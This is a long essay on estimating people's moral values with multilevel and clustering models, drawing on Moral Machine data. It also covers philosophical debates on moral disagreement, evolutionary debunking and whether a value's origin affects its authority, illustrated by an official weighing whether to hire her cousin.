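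The estimate is lower than her score because moderate officials are more common than extreme ones. Most officials who score 0.9 therefore have a lower true weight and scored above it by chance. If she answered four times as many questions, the error variance would fall to 0.0075 and her estimate would rise to 0.84. A model like Kim's estimates many weights at once in the same way, though the logistic function makes the arithmetic harder.

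Partial pooling is most useful when there is little data on some people. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) describes 70 young psychiatric inpatients with autism, 17 of whom had no recorded aggressive episodes. A separate model for each patient could not estimate how strongly one episode tended to trigger another in those 17, but a partially pooled model could estimate this using the other patients' data. Similarly, someone who used the Moral Machine once may never have seen a dilemma about a doctor. The model would estimate the weight she gives to doctors from her group's weight, adjusted for her other answers.

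### What the prediction test measured

Kim and colleagues tested their model on 130,000 decisions by 10,000 randomly chosen respondents, who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They drew samples of 4 to 128 respondents, fitted the model to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five.

Kim and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The first gave everybody the same weights for the original characters, and the second did the same for the abstract features. The third gave each person separate weights but learned nothing about one person from another. They report that abstract features, personal differences and a shared group, each missing from at least one of the simpler models, all made their model more accurate. Their model also improved as the sample grew, while the third model did not.

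This is good evidence that other people's answers help predict a person's choices when she has given only a few, but it doesn't show a cultural level, because Kim and colleagues treated each sample as a single group. Pooling would have helped even if all the visitors had belonged to one population with no cultural differences. To detect a cultural level, researchers would need to fit two models to the same respondents and compare them, one with a single worldwide group and one that also gives each country its own weights.

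Country may be a useful way to group people. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) cites a 2018 finding that grouping Moral Machine respondents by country improved accuracy, perhaps because of cultural similarities. But people in a country also share laws and often have similar levels of wealth, which could also explain the improvement.

The model also didn't learn any universal values. The only level above the group's weights is a prior, a starting assumption about what those weights are likely to be. Kim and colleagues centred it on zero, which means that a feature makes no difference, rather than estimating the centre from many groups. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had suggested that group norms might vary around a universal prior, with every group valuing kin highly but differing more over the in-group. They didn't build that level either.

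The weights also depend on which features researchers include. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted a similar choice model, without groups or individual differences, to more than 12 million Moral Machine decisions. It predicted 76.3% of choices correctly, against 77.4% for a neural network, which can learn combinations of features for itself. Despite the small gap, the choice model made some large errors. In one dilemma, 78% of people saved a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally rather than a cat that was crossing legally, but the model predicted only 41%. It added separate penalties for breaking the law and for making the car swerve, whereas people mostly disregarded both when choosing between a human and an animal.

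Adding six features, including whether a dilemma set humans against animals or old against young, raised the accuracy to 77.1%. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) used the same approach to find subtler effects, such as people's tendency to treat criminals as less than human, and confirmed them in new experiments. If countries differ in an effect that the model omits, its estimates may show a false difference in some other weight.

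### Adding species, society and institution

Kim's model has two levels, the group and the person. A model that matched the sources of values more closely might have four:

personal weight = species level + society's deviation + institution's deviation + person's deviation

Suppose the species-level weight on extra concern for kin is 0.5. The official's society adds 0.2, the civil service subtracts 0.3 and her own history adds 0.1, so her weight is also 0.5. The model would treat each deviation as a draw from a distribution centred on zero and estimate how much the deviations vary at each level.

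The levels are hard to separate because choices depend only on their total. We can add a constant to one level and subtract it from another without changing any prediction. The table shows two ways to divide the average weights of three societies between levels.

| | First division | Second division | Total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species level | 0.5 | 0.6 | |
| Deviation of society A | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
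| Deviation of society B | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Deviation of society C | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

No amount of data about choices could show which division is right, so statisticians say the levels are not identified. The usual remedy is to require the deviations to average zero, or to use a prior that favours small deviations. The squared deviations add up to 0.08 in the first division and 0.11 in the second, so such a prior favours the first.

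This gives a definite answer only by adopting the convention that the species level is roughly the average of the societies the researchers sampled. If they replaced society C with another society like A, the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.63, even though nobody's values had changed.

Institutions raise the same problem. Suppose researchers study only civil servants in one country, who average 0.4, and only farmers in another, who average 0.6. The gap might come entirely from the countries or entirely from the occupations. Studying both occupations in both countries would separate the two effects if an occupation has about the same effect in each country. Even then, the institution's deviation would include differences between the people who join the civil service and those who don't.

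A model also needs data from many societies to measure how much societies vary. With three, the true standard deviation between societies could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times the observed one. With 60, the range would be about 0.85 to 1.2 times. These figures assume bell curves and independent societies. Neighbouring countries tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is greater.

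It is hard to separate how strongly people feel from how carefully they answer. If two outcomes differ in utility by 2, the logistic function gives an 88% chance of choosing the better one. Halving all the weights reduces the difference to 1 and the chance to 73%. But someone with strong values who clicks carelessly could also choose the better outcome 73% of the time, so a country with many careless respondents would seem to care less about everything.

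Repeating questions over time can help distinguish a lasting value from a passing mood, which a single session can't do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that data sets with many records for each user allow researchers to measure how stable one person's answers are and how much people differ. Repetition has limits, though, because people may remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent.

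Another approach estimates only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. In *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026), each person has a partial order, which can leave some options unranked relative to each other, and the model pulls these personal orders towards a central one. This suits someone who cannot say whether loyalty or fairness matters more. But the model has only a central order and personal orders, so it doesn't separate societies from institutions.

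### People with more than one group

People's memberships overlap, so they don't fit neatly into a model that nests institutions inside societies. The official may be a Catholic, a civil servant, a member of a clan and the daughter of immigrants, and her church has members in many countries. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people belong to several groups, some of which observers can't see, but they leave this to later work.

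One remedy is to give each membership its own deviation:

personal weight = worldwide average + country + religion + occupation + person's deviation

If a person grew up in two countries, the model could count half of each country's deviation. Researchers would have to choose those shares, and ten years of childhood may matter more than ten years of adulthood. The formula also assumes that the effects of different memberships add up, but being Catholic may affect people differently in a country where nearly everyone is Catholic than in one where Catholics are a persecuted minority.

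If a model gave every combination of country, religion and occupation its own effect, it would soon run out of data. With 60 countries, five religions and ten occupations, there are 3,000 combinations. A survey of 90,000 people would average 30 people per combination, and many combinations would have few people or none.

Another remedy is to group people by their choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues proposed a model in which everyone agrees on what each value means, but clusters of people weigh the values differently. They applied it to 388 Swiss rail travellers, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The values were saving time, saving money and comfort.

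A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three sets matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers fell into a cluster whose members mainly valued comfort, 88 into a time cluster and 38 into a cost cluster. Business trips made up 23% of the time cluster but only 9% of the whole sample, although the model did not use trip purpose to form the clusters. This suggests that the clusters are meaningful, but also that they may partly reflect travellers' situations. Someone who chooses a fast train when her employer pays may choose a cheap one on holiday.

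The shared level in this model is an assumption rather than a finding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined saving time by journey length and saving money by price, and counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. The model reproduced these definitions perfectly, but the travellers had never said what comfort meant to them. When one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the model could rank either as more comfortable. The researchers suggest this may be why the single set of weights fell almost entirely on comfort.

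The number of groups is also uncertain. The procedure always used as many clusters as the researchers allowed, up to 12. Two clusters scored best on their index, which balances accuracy against how distinct the clusters are, but they preferred three because the gain in accuracy was more noticeable. Each traveller belonged to only one cluster, so the method replaces a person's overlapping group memberships with a single new one.

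Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to sequences of decisions, where early choices affect later ones. They tested it in artificial environments and again assumed near-consensus about what values mean, giving medicine as an example of a field where it exists. Such agreement is less likely about fairness in hiring, which one person may take to mean equal treatment and another a duty to repay those who helped her.

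### What happens to minorities

Partial pooling reduces the average error across a population, but it can increase the error for a minority. Suppose that 90% of the officials in the earlier example belong to a majority whose average weight on kin is 0.45, and 10% belong to a minority whose average is 0.95. The overall mean is still 0.5, and the variance between persons is still 0.04 if the variance within each community is 0.0175.

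A model without information about the two communities pulls everyone's estimate towards 0.5. The average estimate for the minority falls from 0.95 to about 0.76, while the average for the majority rises only from 0.45 to 0.47. The error is nine times as large for the minority. If the model included the fact that the official who scored 0.9 belonged to the minority, it would estimate her weight at 0.93 instead of 0.73.

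Researchers can avoid much of this by giving the minority its own mean, but they have to know that the minority exists and question enough of its members. With five respondents, the margin of error for the minority's mean would be about ±0.19, and a multilevel model would also pull that mean towards the majority's. Clustering might discover a minority that nobody had thought to ask about, though it might also miss a small one or split a continuous range of opinion into artificial camps. Researchers could also use a distribution that makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does, which would pull unusual people's estimates towards the average less but leave more noise in them.

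Even without a minority, the estimates taken together make people look too similar. In the original example, the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.20, but the standard deviation of the partially pooled estimates is only 0.15. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests checking whether the individual predictions, combined, reproduce the range of answers in the population. A model can pass this check and still assign the wrong values to particular people.

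Averaging the weights to reach a collective decision can put minorities at a disadvantage again. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed such a system, using 18 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. Kim and colleagues called it a natural complement to their model. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that averaging gives a minority less than its proportionate share of disputed cases, even when everyone reports their values honestly and accurately. In their model, a minority of 25% would win about 20% of disputes if the two groups disagreed in half of all cases, and only about 9% if they disagreed in five-sixths of them.

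Averaging causes this loss, so better estimates of individuals would not prevent it. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would give the minority its share of the decisions on average, but would leave serious ones to chance. Voting rules designed to give groups proportional influence are another possibility.

### A worldwide average is not an inheritance

The part of a value that everyone shares isn't necessarily inherited. Suppose a model with enough societies, overlapping memberships and well-measured minorities estimates that people worldwide give relatives an extra weight of 0.5. That weight could be entirely inherited, or people might develop a weight of 0.7 without formal schooling and schools everywhere might reduce it by 0.2. The model would estimate 0.5 in either case, because it can't detect the effect of something that never varies. The group and personal parts of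 a value could also each have several sources.

| Level in the model | Sources that could contribute |
|---|---|
| Worldwide average | Inherited needs; experiences common to every childhood; schooling or laws that have spread across the world |
| Society's deviation | Beliefs passed between generations; national laws; an inherited response to local danger; differences in translation |
| Institution's deviation | Present incentives; values learned at work; differences between those who join and those who don't |
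| Person's deviation | Temperament; experience; reflection; membership of a group that the model omits |

Inherited dispositions could therefore affect every level. Calling the top level "worldwide average" instead of "species" would at least avoid building the conclusion into the name. Even that name would be too broad for the Moral Machine, since its visitors were not representative of the world's population.

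Researchers can add possible causes to the model, such as the intensity of kinship in each society. If the differences between societies then shrink, kinship may explain some of them, but so may anything correlated with it. Stronger evidence comes from cases where one source changes while the others stay much the same, as when the Chinese government assigned similar people to rice and wheat farms. A multilevel model can estimate how large the resulting difference is and how much it varies from farmer to farmer. But the way the government assigned the farmers, rather than the model, justifies attributing the difference to farming.

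## Does the source of a value decide how much weight it deserves?

The official could know where her loyalty to her cousin comes from and still not know whether to hire him. Suppose researchers proved that she would not feel this loyalty if her grandmother hadn't taught it to her. That would explain the loyalty, but to conclude that she should ignore it, we would need a further premise, such as that people should disregard whatever their grandmothers taught them. Philosophers have looked for more plausible premises, some to argue that the origins of our values discredit them, and others to argue that the right kind of origin counts in a value's favour.

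Much of the argument concerns moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is correct, the source of a value matters mainly as evidence of whether the value is right.

### Disagreement between societies

In 1977 the Australian philosopher John Mackie used the variety of moral codes to argue that there are no objective values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he thought that moral codes reflect ways of life. He suggested that people "approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous life", rather than living monogamously because they approve of it. He found this more plausible than the idea that all societies perceive the same objective values but most perceive them very badly. He did not think disagreement alone ruled out objective values, since scientists disagree too, but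 he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate.

People might approve of monogamy only because they live with it, and monogamy might still be right, so Mackie's explanation doesn't by itself show that there are no moral truths. To reach that conclusion, a critic has to add that if there were moral truths, people would mostly agree about them if everyone knew the relevant facts, reasoned well and set self-interest aside. The argument then depends on whether moral disagreements would survive under those conditions. Philosophers call disagreements that would survive "radical".

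Many disagreements probably aren't radical. People who argue about the death penalty often disagree about its effects. Other differences come from circumstances. Suppose the official's country has no unemployment benefit, and her cousin's children will go hungry if she turns him down. In another country, the state would feed them. People in both countries could agree that nobody should abandon those who depend on them, yet reach different verdicts about whether she should give him the post.

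In a 1954 study of the Hopi, the American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a disagreement that facts and circumstances could not explain. He reported that Hopi children played roughly with captive birds, which seldom survived, and that adults did not object. White Americans did object, and Brandt found no factual belief, such as a Hopi belief that birds feel no pain, that explained the difference. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams replied that such a claim is very hard to establish. Brandt would have had to know that both peoples understood the act in the same way, and people rarely mention the assumptions they find most obvious. Likewise, an anthropologist who reports that a people approve of hiring cousins needs to know whether they think of a public post as a service to strangers or as part of a family's income. Moody-Adams's objection makes hidden agreement as difficult to prove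 as radical disagreement.

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias thought they had found a better case in the United States. They relied on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who attributed some of the violence among white southerners to a culture of honour. Many early settlers in the South came from herding peoples, who protected their livestock from thieves partly by being known for violent revenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, describes two of the experiments. In the first, the researchers sent hundreds of employers a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. Some letters said he had killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight, and others said he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were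 more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

In the second experiment, a stranger bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85% among southerners and about 35% among northerners. Testosterone rose by about 14% among southerners and about 5% among northerners.

Doris and his co-authors argue that realists can't easily explain this difference away. Southerners aren't necessarily making exceptions for themselves, because they can accept that any man may answer an insult with violence. Both groups know the relevant facts, including that the stranger's remark was an insult. And there is no evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners.

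The experiments provide only modest support for radical disagreement. Hormone levels indicate how upset someone is, which is different from what he thinks is right. The letters are better evidence, but an employer can sympathise with a killer without approving of the killing. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that the two groups may differ only in how strongly they disapprove. They prefer the example of the Maya villagers who judged harmful omissions to be as bad as harmful actions. Nobody has established that either difference would survive long and careful reflection, and Doris and his co-authors call their conclusions tentative.

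*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) disputes Nisbett and Cohen's explanation and describes honour as a set of rules for competing for prestige. On this account, honour differs from liberal morality even more deeply than Doris and Plakias supposed. But the principles of honour still appeal to people and seem plausible in some contexts, and the article takes this as a sign that there are several genuine values rather than none.

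Realists sometimes reply that people on both sides of a dispute share the same values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, rejects a reply of this kind. The reply doesn't resolve the official's case, because two societies that both value loyalty and fairness can still have a moral dispute about which should prevail.

Realists can also concede that some disagreement is radical. Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, concludes that disagreement about right and wrong does not undermine realism. A realist can hold that people can discover some moral truths but not all, or that self-interest distorts judgment more in ethics than in chemistry. If there is a truth about nepotism, the disagreement shows that some people are wrong about it, but the official can't tell from the disagreement whether she is one of them.

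### Did evolution give us our values or the truth?

Evolutionary debunking arguments threaten even the values that everyone shares, which are a natural fallback when people disagree. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia. But the pill would have made you believe it even if it were false, so you no longer have any reason to hold the belief.

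In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has affected our values in a similar way. People think they have reason to promote their relatives' interests, and that they owe more to their children than to strangers. Ancestors who thought so probably left more descendants, whether or not they were right.

Street presents moral realists with a dilemma. If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to the right values. If selection did lead us towards moral truth, realists must explain how knowing that truth helped our ancestors to reproduce. The simpler explanation, which doesn't rely on moral truth, is that caring for relatives helped them to reproduce.

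If Street is right, finding that every society values loyalty to kin does not make that value more trustworthy, because natural selection would tend to produce it. We then have at least as much reason to doubt the embodied component as the cultural one.

Street rejects realism but still holds that there are moral truths, which depend on what people value. If she is right, learning where a value came from need not discredit it. Similarly, learning how a rule of table manners arose doesn't make you doubt that breaking it is rude, because rudeness depends only on people's attitudes. However, on this view, two officials who start from different values may have reason to make different choices, even if neither has made a mistake.

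Some realists answer that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we can apply to ethics as we do to mathematics. Mathematicians could discover advanced theorems without natural selection having favoured belief in them. Others suggest that evolution pointed us towards some moral truths indirectly. If survival is usually good, creatures that evolved to value survival will usually be right about it, even though its goodness played no part in their evolution. Critics object that this defends our moral beliefs by assuming one of them. Realists reply that we can't check our eyesight without using our senses either. The comparison is only partly fair, because we can check a visual impression by touch or with a ruler, but nobody has an equally independent test for a moral belief.

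Street's biological explanation is also weaker than it looks. Cofnas (2020), who shares her doubts about realism, uses the incest taboo to show why in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*. According to a popular theory, humans evolved an aversion to sex with people they grew up with, and this produced the taboo on sex between siblings. But the taboo is about siblings, not people who grew up together, and it applies to everyone, whereas an aversion concerns only one's own behaviour. Similarly, an evolved wish to help relatives could explain the official's warm feelings for her cousin without explaining a rule that all officials should help their relatives.

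Cofnas thinks that moral realism still faces a problem, because some combination of instinct, self-interest and power could have produced these rules. If we can explain all our moral beliefs without moral facts, he argues, we have no need to suppose that such facts exist. But he acknowledges that these explanations are speculative and show only how our beliefs might have arisen. How much they discredit the beliefs depends on how much we expect moral facts to explain.

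Other philosophers use debunking selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution discredits most everyday moral beliefs, but not the principle that we should promote everyone's good impartially, because natural selection is unlikely to have favoured it. If they are right, the official should discount her loyalty to her cousin and choose whoever would do the most good, which probably means the stranger. Cofnas replies that if a merely possible evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit loyalty to kin, an explanation of that kind should also discredit impartial benevolence, and he supplies one.

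An argument that discredits every value is also hard to act on. Dale and Saad, who ask what debunking implies for designers of AI systems, point out that we could correct our values only by relying on other values, which would be just as suspect. They consider such arguments less plausible than selective ones, because rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs.

### Is moral agreement a sign of truth?

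If people have some ability to recognise moral truths, we might expect societies to agree more over time, as they have about astronomy. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that societies are converging on liberalism, a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Many societies once accepted slavery, but it is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

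Huemer argues that neither genes nor culture alone can explain these changes. Americans rejected racial segregation within a few decades, far too quickly for natural selection. Culture can change that fast, but this doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction on slavery, torture, war and the treatment of women. Industry might have made slavery unprofitable, but it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had changed attitudes to the other issues at the same time. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and people are gradually discovering this.

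Huemer proposes a way moral beliefs could become more accurate over time. In every society, a few people see its moral errors slightly better than their neighbours do. They rarely see the whole truth, because it is hard to think far outside one's own culture. John Locke, for instance, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Such reformers tend to be reflective and influential, so they persuade others, and the next generation can go a little further. Huemer argues that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then its abolition was to be expected. He doesn't claim that the injustice of slavery acted on people like a physical force.

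Huemer also considers whether humans might have inherited a conditional rule that makes them liberal when they are safe and prosperous, an example of what Tooby and Cosmides called evoked culture. He finds this implausible because rich, secure aristocrats were often the oppressors, and because humans lived in poor societies for almost all of the time in which such a rule could have evolved. Cofnas discusses a similar theory that danger makes people hostile to outsiders and safety makes them more inclusive. He accepts part of it, but objects that men's oppression of women was not caused by fear of them as a dangerous outside group.

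Huemer overstates the agreement. He struggles to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but the share of Pakistanis who want children to learn obedience has risen, and national averages in the World Values Survey moved apart on most questions between 1981 and 2022. Four decades is a short time compared with the centuries-long trend he describes, but much of his evidence for that trend concerns laws and behaviour, which can change for reasons other than values, as when governments ban slavery because of foreign pressure or to win a war.

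Cofnas accepts that there has been a trend towards liberalism but explains it without appealing to moral truth. Most people dislike being abused, so they push for better treatment whenever they have enough power. Nomadic foragers seem to have secured better treatment long ago. In every such society that anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from one another. Farming later supported much larger populations, with rulers and armies that ordinary people could not easily resist. On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to an older arrangement.

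Cofnas adds that one group's success encourages others to make their own demands. The men who led the French Revolution demanded equality for themselves but denied it to women, and Olympe de Gouges responded with a declaration of women's rights. Cofnas implies that if the men had discovered that people are equal, they would not have left women out. Empathy also makes people more willing to grant such demands, especially from those they live among. And as governments become better at preventing violence, people get used to peace and become more sensitive to cruelty. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, though Americans surely disapproved of murder just as much before.

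Self-interest and familiarity would also explain why people apply liberal values less to foreigners. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and only 6% thought it spent too little, although aid was less than 1% of the federal budget.

A realist can accept much of this history and argue that empathy is one of the ways we perceive that cruelty is wrong. Cofnas replies that empathy evolved because helping relatives and cooperative partners was advantageous, so we have no reason to think it tracks moral truth. But that is another debunking argument, and someone who rejected Street's will probably reject this one. Cofnas says that people's existing views about realism will affect which explanation they find more convincing, and he concludes only that moral agreement by itself supports neither side.

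The spread of impartial hiring would be just as ambiguous. Most families lack connections, so examinations could spread simply because most applicants gain from them. They could also spread because people recognise that favouritism is unfair.

### Many moralities, but not any morality

The American philosopher David Wong takes a position between realism and the view that any morality is acceptable. He regards morality as something people developed so that they could cooperate and live worthwhile lives, so human needs limit which moralities are acceptable. For example, children need years of care, and people won't go on helping those who never help them in return, so an adequate morality must provide for raising children and returning help. But more than one morality can meet these needs. One that puts individual rights first and one that puts relationships and community first may both work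 well enough. Wong is a relativist because he denies that every moral question has a single correct answer, but he can still say that some answers are wrong.

On Wong's view, human needs rule out a morality that lets the official appoint an incompetent cousin as a surgeon, but they may not settle which of two competent applicants she should choose. Wong also thinks that people who come to understand a rival morality often see good reasons for its priorities and become less certain that only their own are right. The official might see her relatives' expectations this way even if she decides not to meet them.

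The main difficulty is where Wong's limits come from. Caste systems have helped large numbers of people cooperate for centuries. Wong can exclude many of these systems because he also requires that a morality be justifiable to the people who live under it, without relying on false beliefs about them. This requirement is attractive but hard to derive from human needs alone. Someone who thinks order matters more than consent would reject it, so the limits rest partly on a moral ideal.

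Relativists also have to explain how people with different moralities can disagree. If "she may hire her cousin" is true by one society's standards and "she may not" is true by another's, both speakers may be right, and it isn't obvious what they are arguing about. Some relativists answer that the disagreement is a conflict between what the speakers want to happen. Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street have argued for relativism from a theory of meaning on which, roughly, we should interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true. If two societies apply the word "wrong" to very different acts, they may then mean different things by it. Dogramaci (2021) criticises this argument and contends that, on the most attractive theories of what words and concepts refer to, moral disagreement gives us no reason to abandon realism.

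Realists can reach a similar practical conclusion by saying that some moral questions have correct answers, but others don't because the values involved can't be measured against each other. But if the official's dilemma had no correct answer for this reason, thoughtful people should notice and stop insisting on one, and many don't.

### When does an origin discredit a value?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief or practice as enough to settle whether it is correct. Suppose a king introduced examinations for public office to keep rival noble families out of his treasury. A critic who concludes centuries later that impartial hiring is nothing more than a tool of royal power commits this fallacy. Citizens may now have good reasons to want impartial officials, such as better hospitals and an equal chance of a job for their children, and the king's motives don't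 affect those reasons. Approving of the examinations because a saint had invented them would be equally mistaken.

The medieval Church is a similar case. If Schulz and colleagues are right, bishops who restricted cousin marriage unintentionally made Europeans more impartial towards strangers. People can approve of that impartiality without sharing the bishops' views on marriage.

Origins matter when someone's only reason for holding a value depends on them. If an official favours impartiality only because it feels right, it matters how she came to feel that way. If she learned it from rulers who profited from her obedience, or from a story that turns out to be false, she has lost her reason, though she may still be right. The conditions in which a value arose can also disappear. Violent revenge may have protected herds where there were no police, but that reason has little force in a modern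 city. Someone who still defends honour needs another reason, such as that a life without it is not worth living.

People often worry that they would have held different values if they had grown up elsewhere. The worry has some basis, since some philosophers think that a belief isn't knowledge if the same method could easily have led to a false one. Huemer replies that many of our scientific beliefs would also have been different elsewhere. Most people believe that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because experts in their society say so, and in ancient Egypt they would have trusted experts who said something else. They still know the Earth's age, because their society reached the figure by a reliable process. In his view, we should therefore ask how a culture came to hold a value, not merely whether a person got the value from her culture.

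By this standard, impartial hiring would gain support if people had adopted it after long public argument in which both rejected applicants and officials' relatives could complain, and less support if an army had imposed it. Either way, the history is only evidence. The comparison with science also has a weakness. We can check methods of dating rocks against one another, but we can hardly judge whether public argument leads to moral truth without already having some idea of what is right. Huemer himself says it seems illegitimate to show that one's culture is reliable by assuming the values one learned from it. He therefore needs the worldwide trend towards liberalism, so Cofnas's rival explanation of that trend seriously weakens his case.

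### Five rules for the official

The sources in a layered model cannot by themselves settle conflicts between values. The table lists five rules for settling conflicts by source, and each adds a moral premise that no discovery about the sources could supply.

| Rule | Verdict on the hiring | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only what all societies share | The cousin if fairness is not shared; otherwise none | Agreement gives a value its authority |
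| Let the deeper layer prevail | The cousin if "deeper" means older; the stranger if it means more general | Older, or more general, values deserve more weight |
| Seek a shared aim behind opposed positions | The stranger, with other help for the cousin, if both sides accept this | People's aims matter more than their particular demands |
| Leave the choice open within limits | Either applicant | Only the limits bind everyone |
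| Follow local values locally | The cousin in some places and the stranger in others | People ought to follow the values of the place where they act |

Whether a value counts as shared depends on the evidence and on how broadly one describes it. Curry and colleagues found approval of helping kin in most of their 60 societies but of fair division in only a few. If fairness doesn't count as shared, a rule that favors shared values would put loyalty ahead of it, perhaps only because ethnographers didn't write about fairness. If both values count, the rule gives no reason to prefer either. And no society's specific norm about hiring relatives is likely to be universal, so the rule can't be applied at that level.

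Agreement still gives us some reason to trust a value. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know a disputed moral claim is true if you have no more reason to think your opponent is mistaken than to think you are. Few people dispute that parents should look after their children, so we can be more confident of this than of any view about nepotism. But agreement is weak evidence when the people who agree have poor judgment. A rule of trusting agreement would have required abolitionists to give up their objections when nearly everyone around them accepted slavery.

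Giving priority to the deeper layer seems to favour the cousin, since concern for relatives is far older than civil service examinations. But hostility to outsiders may also be very old. Cofnas cites a survey of studies of small-scale societies in which warfare caused between 8% and 59% of men's deaths, and nobody concludes that we should respect the urge to attack neighbouring groups because it is old. Street's argument is another reason for caution, because the oldest values are the most likely to have been shaped by natural selection. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would instead trust the conclusions of reflection over older impulses.

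The age of a value can affect how easily people follow it. Cofnas suggests that norms are less stable when they frustrate many people's evolved impulses, because people are more likely to resist them. If so, a government that wants impartial officials should not rely on their good intentions. It could remove names from applications or have someone else decide when an official's relative applies. But the difficulty of resisting an impulse doesn't imply that officials may give in to it.

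Sarma and Hay would have the official ask what her relatives and colleagues are trying to achieve. They suggest that some conflicts look fundamental only because our ability to understand other people is limited, and that a more intelligent system might find solutions we have missed. If her relatives want the cousin to have a secure income, and her colleagues want the best person in the post, she could hire the stranger and pay for her cousin's training out of her own salary. This is the most useful of the five rules when it works, since nobody has to lose. But if her relatives think she owes him this particular post, even a more intelligent system couldn't give it to both applicants. The rule also assumes that every aim deserves to be satisfied. If her relatives really want control of the ministry, understanding that would give her a reason to refuse them.

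The fourth rule fits the partial order in Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose that everyone prefers hiring either applicant to leaving sick people without a doctor, but that people disagree about which applicant to hire. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes from best to worst. Two of them put the empty post last, and these are the only two that fit what everyone agrees on:

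stranger > cousin > empty post

cousin > stranger > empty post

The official must fill the post, but she may choose either applicant. The rule accurately reflects how little human nature settles, but it hardly helps her choose. It also doesn't follow from the biology. Dearnaley says explicitly that he is describing what people tend to judge, and makes no claim about what is objectively right. Turning his description into a rule requires the further claim that people ought to stay within the limits of their evolved preferences. He doesn't always accept that claim himself. When an evolved taste, such as the one for sugar, now harms people, he would consult what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Reflection can therefore sometimes override an evolved preference, and it might lead the official to a definite choice.

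Telling the official to follow local values doesn't give her a clear answer, because the values around her conflict. Her village expects her to hire the cousin, her office expects her to hire the stranger, and the written law may require the same as her office even though everyone ignores it, so someone has to decide which of these counts as local. Powerful people may also have shaped the local values for their own benefit, as when ruling families teach that everyone owes them deference. And the premise that people ought to follow local values is meant to apply everywhere, so a relativist can't defend it merely by pointing out that moralities differ.

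One good reason to respect local expectations is that people have made plans around them. A villager who paid for the official's schooling because he trusted her to help his son has a complaint if she refuses. But a stranger who studied for years because the government promised a fair examination also has a complaint if she favors the son. Both complaints depend on promises and reliance, and the official can weigh them without knowing whether loyalty or impartiality came first.

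She may also be unsure which moral premise to accept. For AI systems facing this kind of uncertainty, Dale and Saad favour a moral parliament, in which each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how credible one finds it, and the delegates bargain and vote. If the official gave 60% of the seats to impartiality and 40% to loyalty, a simple majority vote would always choose the stranger. Bargaining might also get the cousin something, such as help finding other work. She would still have to decide how many seats each view deserves, and whether a minority should get its way on the matters it cares about most.
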